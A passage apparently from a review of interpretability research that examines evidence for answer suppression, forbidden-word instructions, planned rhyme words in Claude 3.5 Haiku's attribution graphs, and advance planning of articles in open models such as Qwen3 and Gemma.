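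The researchers kept only lists in which all three answers were correct, leaving 116 to 1,285 lists per model and task. They applied the logit lens separately to the output of each attention layer and each MLP layer. At every step, the MLP layers in the middle and later parts of the network raised the scores of all three answers, including those already on the list. From about layer 28 of 32, both the attention and MLP layers lowered the scores of answers the model had already given.

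This account of promotion followed by suppression comes from lens readings, but two interventions support parts of it. In the first, Yan and Jia added noise to the internal states for the earlier answers, which disrupted the next prediction. Restoring selected components to their normal values raised the probability of the next answer by up to about 0.55. The earlier answers therefore strongly affect the next one, but this does not show that they do so by suppression.

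In the other, more specific intervention, the researchers set to zero the attention from the last token to the earlier answers, then measured what the MLP layers added. Without this attention, the late MLP layers pushed the earlier answers down less. They also gave less support to new answers, so "Beijing" on the list apparently helps the model recall "Shanghai" as well as avoid a second "Beijing". This is causal evidence about the MLP layers' outputs. A direct test of the whole account would be to disable the suppressing attention and count how often the model repeats an answer.

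Yan and Jia also found that heads that often promote one of the relevant words tend to suppress one often. They suggest that recall and suppression may not be independent. However, they counted a head as promoting if it raised any of four words well above the average for its layer, and as suppressing if it lowered any of them well below that average. A head with unusually large outputs could easily meet both conditions, so the correlation may reflect only the size of the outputs.

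The model clearly represents several suitable answers here, and something suppresses the ones it has already used. But the model can make "Beijing" less likely because it is already on the list, without comparing it with the other cities. The choice between "Shanghai" and "Guangzhou" would be more interesting, and this suppression doesn't explain why "Shanghai" wins.

### Words that the prompt forbids

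An instruction can also rule out an answer before the model has written anything. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave the 28-layer model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions with an obvious one-word answer. The model answered each question with and without an instruction not to use that word, for instance not to say "Paris" when naming the capital of France. It answered each of the 2,500 questions 16 times under the instruction.

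The instruction failed more often when the obvious answer was stronger. When the forbidden word had a probability below 0.2 without the instruction, the model used it anyway in 5 percent of cases. When the probability was at least 0.8, it did so in 44 percent.

In the logit lens readings, the forbidden word's probability stayed near zero through layer 21, counting from zero, then rose sharply with or without the instruction to avoid the word. It peaked around layer 25 and then fell when the model obeyed, but kept rising when the model disobeyed. For questions with a very strong obvious answer, the instruction lowered the final probability of the word's first token from 0.93 to 0.22 when the model obeyed, but only from 0.94 to 0.86 when it disobeyed.

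Direct logit attribution shows that, for the same strong answers, the last layer's MLP added 9.7 to the forbidden word's logit when the model obeyed and 12.4 when it disobeyed. The layer's attention subtracted 1.2 and 0.8, respectively. The MLP therefore promoted the word even when the instruction worked, but less strongly, and this accounts for most of the difference between obeying and disobeying in that layer. So the apparent suppression in the probabilities is partly weaker promotion. Some difference between the groups is inevitable, though, because Rana sorted the questions by whether the forbidden word appeared in the model's most likely answer.

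Rana then used activation patching on 250 questions. In the run with the instruction, he replaced the state at the answer position, one layer at a time, with the state from the run without the instruction. The table shows how this changed the forbidden word's probability.

| Layer after which the state was replaced | When the model had obeyed | When it had disobeyed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 17 | less than 0.01 either way | less than 0.01 either way |
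| 18 to 19 | +0.01 to +0.03 | −0.01 to 0 |
| 20 to 23 | +0.01 to +0.06 | −0.05 to −0.14 |
| 24 to 25 | +0.02 to +0.07 | −0.14 to −0.15 |
| 26 to 27 | +0.24 to +0.38 | −0.11 to −0.14 |

The largest number, +0.38 at layer 27, is only the instruction's total effect in the average successful case. Layer 27 is the last layer, so replacing its output reproduces the answer the model gives without the instruction.

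The row for layers 24 and 25 is more informative. After such a replacement, the last few layers receive a state that the model computed without the instruction, yet the forbidden word regains at most 0.07 of the 0.38 probability it had lost. This is good causal evidence that the remaining layers can produce most of the drop themselves, probably by attending to the instruction earlier in the prompt. Replacing only one layer's attention output never changed the probability by more than 0.10, so no single attention layer at the answer position accounts for the drop.

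The numbers in the last column are negative where the instruction had, on average, made the forbidden word more likely, so that removing its influence made the word less likely. Rana calls this priming, since naming a word can cue the model to produce it. Across the full dataset, the instruction raised the word's probability in 27 percent of failures and 13 percent of successes. In most of the other failures, it lowered the probability by too little or barely changed it.

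The model's heads attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90 percent of failures and 93 percent of successes, so this pattern did not distinguish the two. These figures come from a revised version of the paper, for which Rana corrected several errors and reran every experiment. They still cover only one model and one-word answers.

As with the lists, the late layers lower a word's score because of something in the prompt about that word. If "Paris" is forbidden, they can lower its score without assessing a replacement. The experiments tracked only the forbidden word, so they can't show whether the strength of an alternative affects how far that word's score falls.

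### Letter counts

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue that late layers can also suppress the correct answer. They asked models to count how often a letter occurs in a word, with prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is". The models came from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families and had 2 to 9 billion parameters.

The test had 10,000 prompts, with the right answers divided evenly between 1, 2 and 3. Most models were right only about a third of the time, the rate expected by chance. Qwen and Gemma models gave "1" for nearly every prompt, while Llama models spread their answers across the three numbers. The larger models did no better, and further training to follow instructions left accuracy at around 40 percent.

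Yet probes could read the right count from the models' internal states. At the last token of the word, they were more than 80 percent accurate at most layers, even for words that they hadn't seen in training. They could also read the right count when the model went on to give a wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer, so some of the information seems to be lost before that point.

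The claim that late layers suppress the correct count relies mainly on the logit lens. Datta and colleagues took about 100 prompts that a model had answered wrongly and measured the gap between the probabilities of its answer and the correct count. The table shows how many percentage points each late component added to that gap.

| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP in the second-last layer | 4 | negligible |
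| Attention in the last layer | 9 | 0.2 |
| MLP in the last layer | 8 | 7.5 |

The gap may widen because the last layers raise the wrong answer rather than lower the right one, so a wider gap isn't necessarily a sign of suppression. Datta and colleagues note that their measure captures both changes, but they still call the components suppressive. They also selected prompts that the model answered wrongly, so the gap had to favour the wrong answer by the last layer.

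If a model answers "1" to almost everything, a simpler explanation is that its last layers raise the logit of "1" whatever the word is. Measuring each number's logit separately would help distinguish this from suppression, as would checking whether the same components also raise the logit of "1" when it is the correct answer.

It is also unclear whether the correct count was ever a strong candidate. A probe can find the count in the state at the word "apple" even if the model never turns it into support for "2" at the end of the prompt. According to the paper, the information does not reach a form that influences the output. If so, the correct answer had little support for the late layers to remove.

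Activation patching gives only weak support. The researchers ran pairs of prompts with different words or letters and copied single components' states from one run to the other. In Qwen2.5-3B, copying one late head's state from the run with the correct information moved the result further from the correct answer, by 10 to 15 percent of the original difference between the two runs. No head consistently carried the count from the word to the end of the prompt. A stronger test would be to ablate the last MLP layer, which had a large effect in both models' lens readings, and check whether the correct count then scores highest.

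## Candidate rhyme words found before the line is written: attribution graphs, 2025

In all of these conflicts, the rival answers compete to be the next word. In a rhyming couplet, the rhyme word comes at the end of the second line, and the words before it have to lead up to it. A model could write the line one word at a time and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could have a rhyme word ready before it starts the line. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, uses the second strategy, though they had expected the first. At the line break before the second line, features for two possible rhyme words were already active.

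The evidence comes from attribution graphs, diagrams of how features raised or lowered one another and the output on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one.

### From neurons to an attribution graph

The researchers first train an auxiliary network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers with features that are easier to label than neurons. It takes in the residual stream and predicts what each MLP layer will add to it. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted output of that layer's MLP and of every later one:

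$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the state at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ lists how active each of that layer's features is, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output. The matrices $W$ are learned. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero, and training penalises both prediction error and feature activity, so few features are active at any given token.

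The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 percent, so it leaves out a good deal of what the MLP layers do. For a small 18-layer model, the researchers tried replacing the MLP layers with a transcoder of 10 million features. The modified model gave the same top token as the original on half of the test prompts. These were all prompts that the original had completed correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence.

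That is too unreliable for explaining a particular answer, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. At every layer and token, they add back the transcoder's error as a fixed vector called an error node. They also freeze the attention weights and the rescaling factors at their values from the real run. The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as Claude on that prompt. But nobody can interpret the error nodes, and the graph doesn't show what caused them.

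With these quantities frozen, one feature's direct effect on another is a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

In this formula, $a_s$ is the activity of the earlier feature $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the later feature $t$ on this prompt. The sum of all the effects on $t$ determines whether $t$ passes its threshold. For example, a rhyme feature with an activity of 4 and a connection strength of 0.5 would add 2 to the sum for a "rabbit" feature. A negative strength would subtract from the sum.

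Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. A pruning algorithm keeps the features that most influence the output, directly or through other features. With the default settings, it removes about 90 percent of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20 percent. The researchers then manually group features with similar roles and label each group.

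One of the simpler graphs is for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to make "Austin" more likely. The graph also shows a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

Claude might work differently from the replacement model, so the researchers test each graph by changing the features in Claude itself. They usually suppress a group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activity. When they suppressed the Dallas group, Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas group and activated California features, it answered "Sacramento".

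The change in Claude's output is the most useful result of such a test. Changes in other features are weaker evidence because the procedure fixes the MLP outputs across a range of layers, which guarantees that the effects within that range match the graph. Ameisen and colleagues also compared how the local replacement model and the original model responded to the same disturbance. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

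### Two rhyme words at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude's most probable second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They then traced the attribution graph back from the word "rabbit".

If Claude had improvised the rhyme, most of the support for "rabbit" should have come together at the end of the second line, where features for the rhyme and for the meaning would both have raised it. Instead, an important group of features was active at the line break:

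1. Features at the word "it" activate features for rhymes with "eet", "it" and "et".
2. These activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break.
3. At the end of the second line, the support from the line break activates features that raise the logit of "rabbit".

Other features supported earlier parts of the word, such as the "ab" sound that "rabbit" shares with "grab".

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also steered the model at one token at a time, subtracting the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and adding one for "green" that they had found in another poem. The last word changed only when they steered at the line break. If the "green" feature only made "green" more likely soon afterwards, steering nearer the end of the line should have worked at least as well. The result suggests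 that later positions retrieve the rhyme word from the line break.

The planned word also influenced the words that led up to it, which is backward planning. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features at the line break strengthened features that are usually active before comparisons such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" made Claude choose a different word there, one that suited a line ending in "habit".

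To see how far this influence extends, Lindsey and colleagues repeated their interventions and let the model rewrite the whole line, taking 500 samples for each intervention. They also injected the features for "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time, and often wrote a line that suited the word. For example, a poem about boxes of books ended with "vibrant and green" after one injection and with pages that hop like a rabbit after the other. One line that the paper lists as a success ends in "hare", so the "rabbit" feature may represent the animal as well as the exact word.

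These experiments are strong evidence that a word represented at the line break can control the rest of the line, but weaker evidence about how often Claude plans this way. Features for planned words appeared in only about half the poems examined. In the other half, the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the right word, or the model may not have planned at all. The injections don't show which explanation is right, because they only test what a planned word can do once it has been inserted.

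### Why "rabbit" won

The couplet meets the first condition for weighing options, because Claude represented two possible words at once. Either word could also shape the line, as "habit" did once the researchers suppressed "rabbit". But this doesn't show that the model assessed both words and compared the results.

A process simpler than mutual inhibition could have produced the same behaviour. "Rabbit" and "habit" both get support from the rhyme with "grab it", and the carrot in the first line could give "rabbit" extra support. If the model adds up the support for each word, "rabbit" comes out ahead. Suppressing "rabbit" leaves "habit" as the strongest word, even if neither total affected the other. The published tests measure which words the model writes, and "rabbit" could become less likely only because "habit" had gained support. A better test for mutual inhibition would be to strengthen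 "habit" at the line break and check whether the activity of the "rabbit" features falls.

It is also unclear where Claude settled on "rabbit". A head that attends to the line break copies a mixture of the information there, so it could bring some support for both "rabbit" and "habit" to later positions. The first few words of the line may then determine the choice, because "rabbit" fits well after "His hunger was like a starving" and "habit" hardly fits at all. Claude could therefore have favoured "rabbit" only slightly at the line break and become committed to it as it wrote.

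The injection results suggest that the model didn't check its plan very strictly. None of the first lines printed with these examples rhymes with "green" or "rabbit", yet the model still wrote towards those words. If it had checked them against the rhyme while writing the line, it should often have rejected them. The rhyme may matter only at the start, when it activates the candidates. However, a strong injection could also overwhelm a check that normally works.

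Lindsey and colleagues describe the model as "considering multiple alternatives", which goes further than these experiments can show. They are more cautious about a similar case in medicine. They told Claude about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, pain in the upper right abdomen and other symptoms, and asked which other symptom to ask about. Features for preeclampsia, a serious complication of pregnancy, were active, along with weaker features for alternatives such as gallbladder disease. Claude suggested visual disturbances, a sign of preeclampsia. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude's top answer became decreased appetite, which is common in disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts.

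Again, when the leading candidate was removed, the second-strongest took its place. In another example, Claude suggested asking about chest pain, which helps distinguish the two heart conditions it had represented. A doctor would choose such a question by comparing how likely the symptom is under each condition. But features for both conditions increased support for "chest pain", so Claude could have reached the question by adding up that support. Lindsey and colleagues write that they can't tell from the graph whether the model reasoned about the difference.

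Attribution graphs make some kinds of competition hard to find because, by default, they contain only active features. If support for "rabbit" had pushed the feature for a third rhyme word below its activation threshold, the graph would include neither that feature nor evidence of its suppression. "Rabbit" and "habit" both appear because neither made the other inactive. A graph can therefore make candidates look more independent than they are.

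Cross-layer transcoders can also hide exchanges that span several layers. When the 18-layer model processed a prompt about capital cities, a graph with a separate transcoder for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly strengthening each other. The cross-layer version merged the repeated Copenhagen features into features in the first layer, so this exchange disappeared. If two candidates repeatedly weakened each other, that exchange could disappear from a graph in the same way.

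In their attribution graphs, Lindsey and colleagues often found late features that are active just before a particular word but lower its logit. One of them lowered "rabbit" in the couplet while raising fragments such as "ra" and "bit". The researchers suspect that these features regulate confidence. They resemble the suppression neurons in GPT-2, which also tend to be active when the word they lower is likely. Since the "rabbit" feature responds in contexts where "rabbit" is likely, its activity is not evidence that "habit" suppressed "rabbit".

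### An unwanted 9 and a default refusal

In two other cases from the same paper, features push the answer in opposite directions. In the first, Claude correctly completes the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. By default, features for the sum of 4 and 5 make the answer "9" more likely, which would be correct if the calculation ended there. When other features indicate that a multiplication follows, the sum features also feed into the steps that produce 27.

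The same features therefore support both the wrong answer and the calculation of the right one. A lens might rank 9 first and then 27, which could look like competition between two answers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a similar sequence in Claude Opus 4.5. On the prompt "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", 21 reached the top of the Jacobian lens first, 42 followed about 8 percent of the network's depth later, and the answer, 49, reached the top only in the final layers. As with "Mars" before "red", the top-ranked number changed because the model had completed another step, rather than because the numbers were competing to be the answer.

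Still, 9 has some support as an answer in the code example, and the model has to avoid outputting it. Features for the type of expression help by favouring some uses of the sum over others. This doesn't require comparing 9 with 27 as answers, because the multiplication sign already shows that the calculation isn't finished.

The second case is the choice between answering a question and declining to answer it. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name is unfamiliar, and Claude apologised, saying it couldn't find any record of him. In the graph, features related to sport made the names of sports more likely, but a separate group of "can't answer" features made the apology more likely and had the stronger effect. Features that are active in any conversation with a user directly activate the "can't answer" group, so declining appears to be the default.

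When the question was about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for a known person and a known answer inhibited the "can't answer" group, and Claude answered "Basketball". The researchers tested this explanation by changing several groups of features.

| Name in the question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Activate "known answer" features | Claude names an apparently random sport, such as chess |
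| Michael Jordan | Suppress "known answer" features | Claude sometimes gives an uncertain reply, such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan | Activate "unknown name" features | Claude still doesn't decline |

The first two results support the account, but the third shows that it is incomplete. The researchers also had to use changes much larger than the features' normal activity, which suggests they had found only part of the mechanism.

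This is clearer evidence of inhibition than anything in the couplet, because features that favour one response reduce the activity of features that favour another. But the inhibition depends on whether the name is familiar, and a familiar name doesn't guarantee a correct answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline to answer. Claude had apparently recognised the name and answered without checking whether it knew one of his papers, which a model that weighed answering against declining should have done.

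The circuit also shows how easily a standard graph can miss inhibition. On the Michael Jordan prompt, the "can't answer" features were weaker or inactive, and the graph leaves out inactive features by default. The researchers found them by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a known name and one with an unknown name, and focusing on features active on at least one of the two.

In the small 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that on the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", features related to basketball raised the logit of "basketball" and directly lowered that of "football". Mutual inhibition would also require features for football to lower the logit of "basketball". And a basketball feature could lower the logit of "football" by a fixed amount whenever it is active, even if "football" had no support to begin with.

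### Why the model attends where it does

Because an attribution graph freezes the attention weights, it can show that a head carried information from one word to another, but not why the head attended to the earlier word. Lindsey and colleagues encountered this problem when studying how Claude gave the French opposite of "petit" ("small"). Features for opposites seemed to help turn "small" into "large" by changing where heads attended, but the graph couldn't show this.

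Inhibition can also work through attention. In the naming task, GPT-2 small avoids "John" partly because several heads make the name movers attend less to it. An attribution graph would show the name movers copying "Mary", but it wouldn't show why they attended less to "John". The interventions that Ameisen and colleagues describe also keep attention weights fixed, so they would miss this effect too.

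This limitation makes some graphs almost useless. When Claude answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed little more than that Claude had copied the letter B from the list. It didn't show why Claude copied B rather than A or C. Gaps like this are one reason Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published cases as a biased sample of successes, which can show that a mechanism exists but not that it is common.

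Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to attention, still using Claude 3.5 Haiku. Before the softmax, a head's attention score depends on the state at the position that is looking for information and the state at the position it might draw from. If sparse autoencoders split these states into features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features, plus terms for biases and errors:

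$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, (u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j) + \ldots$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activities of the features at the two positions, $u_i$ and $v_j$ are their directions, and $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix that belongs to the head. A positive term increases attention to a position, and a negative term reduces it. The researchers also calculated how much each head contributed to each connection in the graph, so they knew which heads to examine.

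In the multiple-choice question, a small set of heads responded to "correct answer" features on the text of option B. Kamath and colleagues could redirect the model's answer by weakening those features on B and adding them to A or C. A higher score for one option leaves less attention for the others. This is closer to weighing options than the couplet is, since attention brings the scores for all three years together. But error nodes hid much of how the "correct answer" features arise, so it is unclear whether Claude assesses each year in turn or simply recognises 1945 and ignores the other two.

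The researchers also found attention heads that check a proposed answer. Claude answered "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. One set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another set did so when they did not match. When the researchers changed "yellow" to "red" only in the information that guides these heads, Claude's answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

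There was no clear sign that Claude first worked out the right colour and then compared it with the one in the question. The same heads also helped it judge whether 18 + 5 is 23, apparently by recognising that 18 and 23 are 5 apart. So the model can assess a candidate without first producing its own answer. Weighing "rabbit" against "habit" in the couplet would require assessing each word this way and then comparing the results.

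Inhibition is hard to find even with the extended method. Explaining why a head attended to one word may require knowing why it didn't attend to the others. Kamath and colleagues could calculate the negative terms for every position, but they had to search through them by hand for the important ones.

Other researchers have since tried to make attention easier to trace. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) takes the space in which a head matches positions, splits it into parts with recognisable meanings, and measures how much of an attention score those parts leave unexplained. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a model further so that its heads use fewer connections. The sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90 percent of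 the total attribution in its graphs.

### Other models

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) introduced a library that lets anyone build attribution graphs for popular open models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the approach to Gemma-3-4b-it, a newer Google model that takes both images and text. The paper uses a separate transcoder for each layer and still freezes the attention weights, so its graphs don't show why heads attend where they do.

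*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports evidence of a planned rhyme in a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a different method, the Jacobian lens. The researchers gave the model the first line "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model ended the line with "the coming fight". When the researchers swapped the direction for "fight" with the one for "light", the ending became "morning light". The swap changed both the rhyme and the word before it, just as suppressing "rabbit" had changed "like". The Jacobian lens doesn't rely on transcoder features, so this result makes it less likely that the earlier one was an artefact of the replacement model.

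Results from open models are more mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering at the end of the first line can change the rhyme in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. But in *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui found that, of the models they tested, only Gemma-3-27B causally relied on rhyme information at the line break.

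## Tests of advance planning in open models, 2025 and 2026

Before anyone traced a planned rhyme, researchers had asked whether a model's state at one token holds information about words further ahead. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) showed in *Future Lens* that a single state at some layers of GPT-J was enough to predict the model's output beyond the next token with more than 48 percent accuracy. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) considered two explanations in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* A model might compute something at one position only because it will be useful later, or the computation that helps it predict the next word might also help with later words. Their experiments on ordinary text mostly favoured the second explanation, though preparation for later words increased with model size.

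Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that reading out a future word from a model's internal state doesn't prove planning. If a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many later tokens from the state at "2", even though the model only has to add 2 each time.

They therefore define planning by what a representation causes. In forward planning, a representation at one position causes the model to output a particular word or concept at least two tokens later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write words that lead up to that word or concept. For example, in "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas". If removing that representation changes the answer, the model has planned forward. It has planned backward only if the representation also helped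 to produce "is", which is unlikely because "is" would fit before any city. The "rabbit" couplet from Claude 3.5 Haiku met both conditions.

Hanna and Ameisen also tested a case in which a probe seems to find a plan. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduces a new animal. From the state at the end of the prompt, a probe could predict which of four common animals Llama 3 8B would name, with an F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) of 0.6 to 0.7 at nearly every layer. They then replaced that state, at all layers at once, with the state from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The other animal appeared in less than 10 percent of cases in every model they tried.

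The result doesn't rule out forward planning, because a plan spread over several tokens of the prompt could survive this replacement. But the stories required little backward planning. One model wrote about "a small, curious fox", and those adjectives would suit almost any animal.

### Code and a couplet in Gemma-2-2B

To look for planning in many prompts, researchers need a procedure that doesn't rely on someone reading each attribution graph. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, built one for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They used sparse autoencoders to split the output of each MLP layer into features, and required a planning feature to pass two tests:

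1. **Future-token encoding.** Multiplying the feature's direction by the unembedding puts a later word of the output among the top-scoring tokens.
2. **Precursor influence.** Subtracting the feature at an earlier position changes the next token, changes at least one word in between, and removes the later word from the output.

The researchers called it improvisation if a feature for the later word had an effect only immediately before that word. They did not classify cases where the later word was already in the prompt or where subtracting the feature turned the output into nonsense. Testing every feature at every position would have taken about 42 million runs per prompt, so they first narrowed the search to the 20,000 to 30,000 that mattered most for the next token and tested those in groups.

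The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B was given the line about the carrot that Claude had rhymed with "rabbit", and wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature passed both tests anywhere in the line. Features for sounds and for compulsion (as in "had to grab") supported "habit", but the features that raised its score mattered only at the last word. Nainani and colleagues infer that the model improvised the rhyme. This inference rests on one couplet, however, and their autoencoders may have missed a feature that represented a plan.

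The researchers then applied the procedure to 60 short Python tasks that the model solved correctly. They could classify only 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. In one task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. When it was about to write a comma after the name of the list, some features already favoured the "1" in the later expression "x[1]", which picks out the second element. When the researchers subtracted those features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma. It never wrote the "1", and the program failed its tests.

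This fits backward planning, since the comma allows the expression that contains "1" to follow. But the same features might support both the comma and the "1" because the two often occur together in sorting code. Closing the bracket would then remove the "1" by ending the expression early. The criteria don't distinguish between these explanations.

Another example shows that the criteria can be too loose. In a task about tetrahedral numbers, the procedure traced the plan for a "2" in the formula back to a feature at the word "find" in the instructions. The standard wording of the prompt puts "find" before the name of the number. A transformer can't use later tokens, so at "find" the model had no way to determine which formula it would need. The feature affected the output, but it can't have been a plan for that formula.

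The base version of the model, which had no instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. Nainani and colleagues found planning features in the base model too and suggest that instruction tuning refines planning that already exists. The planned tasks may also have been harder for other reasons.

### Choosing "a" or "an" before the noun

English articles offer a simpler test, because a model has to write "a" or "an" before the noun that determines which is correct. Hanna and Ameisen used prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant", and put one solved example before each. Of the 458 prompts, 353 required "a" and 105 required "an". The researchers tested Qwen3 models, an open family from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

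Every model chose "a" in more than 80 percent of the cases that called for it. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, never chose "an". The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters sometimes chose it, and only the model with 14 billion did so in more than 80 percent of the cases that called for it.

When the researchers supplied the correct article, the smaller models often gave the expected noun, and those above 4B parameters did so more than 80 percent of the time. The smaller models had difficulty using the noun early enough to choose the article.

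The size at which models succeed depends on the task. In a second test, the models read, for example, that there were 5 dogs and 4 of them left, and had to continue "Now there" with "is" if one remained or "are" if more did. The 8B model was already perfect on this test, while smaller ones wrote things like "there are 1 dog". In a Spanish version with "el" and "la", no model chose "la" in more than 60 percent of the cases that needed it, and few features for the planned noun were active.

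Attribution graphs suggest how the 14B model gets from the noun to the article:

1. At the word "is", features for "accountant" are already active.
2. They activate features that raise the score of "accountant" as an output.
3. These activate features that raise the score of "an".

To test this, the researchers set the planning features to zero on prompts a model had answered correctly, and multiplied them by five on prompts it had got wrong. Where "an" was the right answer, setting them to zero made it less likely and boosting them made it much more likely, including in the 4B and 8B models. Boosting the same number of randomly chosen active features did not help. When the right article was "a", neither change had much effect. The models seem to use "a" by default, so the planned noun matters mainly when the right article is "an".

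The planning features affect the output mostly through later features, as the graph shows, and not because the direction for "accountant" happens to point partly towards the unembedding column for "an". Hanna and Ameisen checked this by freezing all the other features, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. The effects became much weaker, and boosting the planning features did harm as often as good.

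They also considered whether the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, in which case choosing "an" would just be starting to write it. They argue that this explanation is much less plausible for "is 1 dog", where they found similar features.

### Why every model seemed to plan the article

*What's the plan?* reports backward planning on "a" and "an" in all 23 models it tested, including models with only 1 billion parameters. This seems to contradict Hanna and Ameisen, who found reliable success only at 14B. Both studies included Qwen3 8B and 14B, so a difference between model families can't be the whole explanation.

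The researchers behind *What’s the plan?* paired 10 nouns that take "an" with 10 that take "a", such as "eye" with "heart" and "elephant" with "whale". They wrote questions that suggested each noun, then averaged a model's internal states over the questions for each. To steer from "eye" to "heart", they added the difference between the two averages, multiplied by 1.5:

$$s_{\text{eye} \to \text{heart}} = 1.5\,\big(\bar{x}_{\text{heart}} - \bar{x}_{\text{eye}}\big)$$

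They added this vector at a single token near the end of the question, at the layer and position where it worked best. Steering towards "heart" made that answer more common. In every model, it also reduced the share of answers containing "an" and increased the share containing "a".

The two studies differ mainly in what they count as success. *What's the plan?* counts any shift in the share of each article when the researchers steer the model towards another noun. Hanna and Ameisen count how often the model picks the right article without steering. Suppose a model gives "an" a probability of 0.3 and "a" 0.7 before "accountant", and steering towards "doctor" lowers "an" to 0.1. The model passes the first test because the planned noun affected the article, but it fails the second because its top choice was "a" even without steering.

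Hanna and Ameisen's boosting experiment supports this explanation. In the 4B and 8B models, features for the planned noun push towards "an", but often too weakly to overcome the default. When these models chose the wrong article, far fewer planning features were active than when they chose the right one. In the 14B model, many were active in both cases. So the planned noun seems to have a weak influence on the article even in models too small to choose the right one reliably.

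The prompts differed too. *What's the plan?* put two solved examples before each question, one with "a bicycle" and one with "an airplane", and kept only questions that at least two of three small models could answer. Hanna and Ameisen gave one randomly chosen example, and more than three quarters of their examples used "a", so their prompts contained less evidence that "an" might come next.

The steering method also has a weakness. Each pair sets a noun that takes "an" against one that takes "a", so the difference between the average states may reflect the coming article as well as the noun. The vector could then change the article directly, and the new article would influence the noun by restricting which nouns could follow, rather than the noun influencing the article.

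The study tested Gemma-3-27B on a similar problem, using questions such as how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost. When the researchers steered the model from the answer "3" towards "1", it switched to "is" in 9.4 percent of cases and to "1" in 9.0 percent. On one prompt, it switched to "is" 93 percent of the time and to "1" 58 percent of the time. Adding "is" to the prompt without steering never made the model write "1", so the changed verb alone could not explain the changed number. This is evidence that the steering vector carried the planned answer.

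In the other direction, steering from "1" towards "3" changed the verb in 52.8 percent of cases and the number in none. The vector can therefore change the word before the answer without changing the answer, which makes the article results weaker evidence for backward planning than the agreement across 23 models suggests. Hanna and Ameisen provide more convincing evidence, because they intervened on features that represent the noun and checked how the effect reached the article.

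### Preparing for a rhyme

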